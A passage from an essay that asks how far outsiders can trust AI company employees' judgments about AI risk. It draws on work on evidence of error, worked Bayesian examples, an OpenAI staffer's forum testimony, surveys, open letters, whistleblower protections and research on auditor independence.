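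Vavova thinks that the deeper problem is evidence of error, which can exist without any disagreement. In her example, you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden images that primed them to read the data that way. You can't conclude that you were in the other half because the data seemed compelling. There is about an even chance that your judgment was distorted, so you have to become less confident even if you have never met anyone who disagrees.

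She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief itself and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. Cohen had such a reason because he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. If he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was far more charismatic than Oxford's, he could reasonably have suspected that the Harvard students were the ones unduly influenced.

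Vavova rejects a stricter rule, that people must revise any belief unless they have independent reason to think they are right. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, because no other beliefs would be left to check them against.

White's and Vavova's explanations fit different parts of the engineer's situation. White's, which concerns disagreement, fits selective hiring. Suppose she formed her view before she applied and the job has never influenced it. Selective hiring can't have distorted her reasoning, but she can infer from it that she is among the more optimistic of the people who might have taken the job. If those who stayed away knew as much as she does, she should move her estimate of the risk towards theirs. Vavova's explanation fits the effect of pay. If pay made everyone in the industry a little too optimistic, they would all have reason to doubt their estimates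 even if they all agreed.

She also needs to know roughly how large the distortion is, but the debating competitions described earlier were far too short to show how much a ten-year career might affect someone's judgment.

### What a reassurance is worth

Someone outside the company can apply Bayes' rule to the same problem. Under this rule, how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

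Suppose that we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a product is safe, and we ask an insider. The numbers here are invented. If the product is safe, she will say so with probability 0.95. If it isn't, she will still say that it is safe with probability 0.80, because of how the company chose her, what it pays her and what she has been able to find out. If she says "safe", the probability that it is safe becomes:

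(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

If she says "unsafe", it becomes:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 20%

Her reassurance hardly changes our estimate because we would probably have heard it either way, but her warning changes it a great deal because she is four times as likely to give one if the product is unsafe. This can be true even if she is honest and careful.

Insiders can also have reasons to give false warnings, for example if they are suing the company or selling a book about it. If the chance of a warning about a safe product were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the same warning would lower our estimate only to 43 per cent.

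### Why ten insiders aren't ten witnesses

If ten insiders all say "safe", their judgments are probably not independent. The same company chose them in the same way and they read the same reports, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If we treated their judgments as independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Together they would multiply the odds by 5.6 and raise our estimate from 50 to 85 per cent.

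Suppose that three-quarters of companies employ only people who would call the product safe whatever the truth was. The other companies don't filter, and each employee there gives the right answer with probability 0.8. If we don't know which kind of company we are dealing with, a single insider is exactly as informative as before:

- If the product is safe, she says so with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95.
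- If it is unsafe, she says "safe" with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80.

When ten insiders all say "safe", however, they probably work for a company that filters, in which case their answers aren't evidence either way. The chance of ten such answers is about 0.78 if the product is safe and 0.75 if it isn't, so they raise our estimate that it is safe only from 50 to 51 per cent, less than a single insider's reassurance would.

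Now suppose that nine say "safe" and one says "unsafe". This can't happen at a company that filters, so we can take all ten answers at face value, and our estimate rises above 99 per cent. Nobody should be that confident in practice, since real filters let some dissent through and colleagues who speak freely still rely on some of the same information. But a company where a few people openly disagree can give outsiders better grounds for confidence than one where nobody does.

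### Which beliefs suit an AI company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts by observing that, in purely financial terms, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company. An AI company that cared only about money would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world rather than the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. The essay argues that a company might make this choice even if nearly all its employees would rather lose the market share.

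Besides selective hiring and the separation of teams, the essay describes a coordination problem. If the company replaces employees who refuse to go along with a decision, they lose their jobs without stopping it. So each employee may comply even though all of them would rather stop. The company can then act against its members' beliefs without changing them. The essay lists these mechanisms to show that they could exist, not to say which matter most.

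It is less obvious which beliefs an AI company needs its staff to have. Employees can think AI is dangerous without being disloyal, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could pose a risk of extinction. A more useful belief for the company is that dangerous systems are coming anyway and that it will handle them better than its rivals would, because employees who believe this can take the danger seriously and still work there.

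A commenter under the essay thinks this reasoning may sometimes be sound, but finds it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies apply it to their own. If staff at each of two companies think their own is the more responsible one, at least one group is mistaken, just as Oxford and Harvard philosophers couldn't both be right about the analytic–synthetic distinction. By Vavova's principle, an employee who thought the two companies were equally responsible before joining one of them should be suspicious if she now thinks hers is clearly better. She could remove that suspicion by pointing to evidence that doesn't depend on her loyalty, such as a commitment that her company kept despite serious disadvantage to itself and the other company broke.

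### Testimony from inside OpenAI

Another commenter, leogao, who writes as a member of OpenAI's staff, described which mechanisms he thinks are at work there. This is one person's testimony, and he presents much of it as a guess.

He calls selective hiring "very real". Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care most tend to leave, largely because of stress. He thinks separating information between teams is probably not a big factor so far, because the company has rarely done it and it wouldn't change how worried many people are. In a large company, it takes constant effort to get teams to talk to each other anyway.

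He also says that the vast majority of his colleagues don't consider extinction from AI a serious possibility, and that most of them probably don't take artificial general intelligence seriously either. He compares them to Amazon employees, who mostly have no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. If he is right, most of the staff don't think much about extinction, so the company doesn't need them to hold a comforting belief about it.

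Dismissals seem to matter little on his account. He knows of only one person who has arguably lost a job at OpenAI for acting on fears of extinction, and he calls the circumstances complicated. More often, people felt sidelined and chose to leave. Safety research gets much more support if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model that customers already use. Another reader objected that if a company's signals discourage worried people from applying and make worried employees feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out.

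The Bayesian example suggests giving these claims different weights. An employee has little to gain from saying that his company repels the people who worry most, so that remark deserves more weight than a reassurance would. His view that OpenAI rarely keeps information from staff is more convenient for the company, and he is badly placed to judge it, since he wouldn't know what the company had kept from him.

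In a 2026 comment, leogao went further and said that extreme distortions affect how safety researchers at AI companies form beliefs. He says they have an incentive to do work that is useful for the product, and little incentive to ask how a method that works today might fail on a more powerful system. They also come to think it is good for their own company to win, which he considers especially strong at Anthropic. He adds that they overestimate what insiders know and dismiss work done elsewhere.

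leogao said that his experience matched a warning Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave Henry Kissinger. Ellsberg told him that people with access to secret information stop listening to anyone without it, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know. It can take them years to notice how often the secret information is wrong. leogao added that most employees of AI companies haven't been there that long.

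He suggested one way to check his claim, which is that typical employees often underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarmingly it will misbehave. But he gave no figures, and another reader replied that plenty of outsiders have also underestimated the speed of progress.

### Outsiders have filters too

People at AI companies can accuse their critics of the same thing. Online communities that worry about AI also select for people who agree, and they give status to those who make the case well. leogao accepts that LessWrong, the forum where he was writing, is distorted in roughly the opposite direction, though he thinks it is much closer to the truth. He recommends spending time in both places and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

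This advice is reasonable, but the truth need not lie halfway between the two groups. Suppose an outside critic is as predictable as the insider, and calls a product unsafe with probability 0.95 if it is unsafe and 0.80 if it is safe. If the insider says "safe" and the critic says "unsafe", the two statements cancel out, and our estimate returns to what it was before we asked them. If other evidence had put the chance that the product was safe at 10 per cent, it should stay at 10 per cent. Only better evidence can change it, such as test results that would have surprised either of them.

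For the same reason, asking insiders about particular facts is more useful than asking them for an overall verdict. An employee who says that a model passed a certain test may be wrong, but somebody else can check the claim. Her opinion that her company is a force for good is less informative, because it mostly reflects the fact that she works there.

### What surveys show

A good survey would ask staff at AI companies and equally qualified outsiders the same questions about the risks of particular systems. No public survey seems to have done this, but two others provide a little relevant evidence.

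In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 per cent. That figure is a useful baseline for judging leogao's remark about his colleagues. Many researchers across the field think extinction is unlikely, so a largely unworried staff isn't enough to show that a company has hired for that view or persuaded its employees of it.

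The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress. In 2025 it reported no systematic difference between the forecasts of people in industry and those of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. AI companies gain when investors expect fast progress, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that people in industry believe whatever is good for business. But industry is a much wider group than the staff of a few leading companies, and most of the questions concern how fast AI will improve and spread, not whether anyone's product is safe.

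### Employees who sign letters

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of AI development. Their public call for restraint suggests that companies have not fully shaped their employees' beliefs, and that some people who work on AI do not want to build it as fast as possible.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though, so their staff weren't defying them by signing it. If a signatory knew that her employer approved, her signature shows less about her own views, since she might have signed out of loyalty or because everyone on her team had, rather than out of conviction. The leading AI companies also employ many thousands of people between them, so the number of signatures is compatible with leogao's claim that most of his colleagues don't take the greatest dangers seriously.

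An earlier letter had far fewer signatures, but each was stronger evidence of independence. In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Current employees of those companies who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Former employees risked less but could still draw on what they had seen.

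Neither letter shows that its signatories are right about the risks. People can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief, as Dorothy Martin's followers did when they waited for a flood. The letters are better evidence of how free employees are to disagree with their company, which affects how much we should believe them when they agree with it.

### Protecting people who disagree

One way to make insiders' statements more informative is to protect people who give warnings. In the first Bayesian example, an insider reports an unsafe product with probability 0.20. If protection raised this to 0.50, she would give more warnings, but her reassurances would also be stronger evidence. Hearing her say "safe" would raise our estimate that the product is safe to 66 per cent instead of 54. A company that really is careful therefore has something to gain from letting its critics speak.

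Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, the company said it wouldn't enforce them. While the terms were in force, outsiders couldn't learn much from the fact that most former employees didn't criticise the company.

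In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar employees from criticising them over risks, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not retaliate against people who went public when those channels failed. A California law that took effect in January 2026 now protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

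The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from research on financial fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 14 per cent of the cases outside health care and 41 per cent of those within it, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. Among the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

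Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study still suggests that employees often know about serious problems and stay silent because they would suffer for speaking up. It is less helpful on dangers that nobody inside has recognised. The study also concerns fraud, which is illegal. An employee who thinks her company is taking too large a risk with AI may be reporting something lawful, about which her managers sincerely disagree, and a court can't easily decide who is right.

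### Assigning a critic

A company can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a decision. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) tested this with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three on a business decision and could ask for further information. Groups tend to ask for information that supports what they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate.

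This is discouraging for a company whose hiring has already filtered out most people who disagree. It can assign anyone the role of critic, but it may have no one left who believes the criticism. But the debaters described earlier moved towards whichever side they had to argue, so an employee whose full-time job is to find faults in a model may come to believe in some of them and become a more genuine critic. Her promotion would have to depend on the faults she finds and not on whether the model ships on time.

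### Who pays the evaluator

Outside evaluators avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the company for a job or promotion. But companies often choose and pay their auditors, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned these factories' auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

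Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It is still much stronger evidence than anything available for protected dissent or assigned critics, because it used random assignment and checked the auditors' reports against actual emissions.

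Evaluators of AI systems work under weaker conditions. METR, a non-profit organisation, and the British government's AI Security Institute both test leading companies' models, but they depend on the companies for access to unreleased ones. Money is a less visible problem. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and many of its employees also plan to donate. Some of that money may go to organisations that assess AI companies or campaign to restrain them. It could have an effect without anyone putting pressure on those organisations, because donors who believe in Anthropic may prefer groups whose work is compatible with its plans. Public funding would avoid this, as would a central fund like the one in Gujarat.

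Outside evaluators can repeat a test of whether a model will help someone break into a computer, but they have no such test for whether a company's plans as a whole are safe enough. On that question they rely on much the same kind of opinion as insiders do, and many of them have worked at the same companies or belong to the same circles. A regulator who wanted a second opinion would learn more from someone with a different background.
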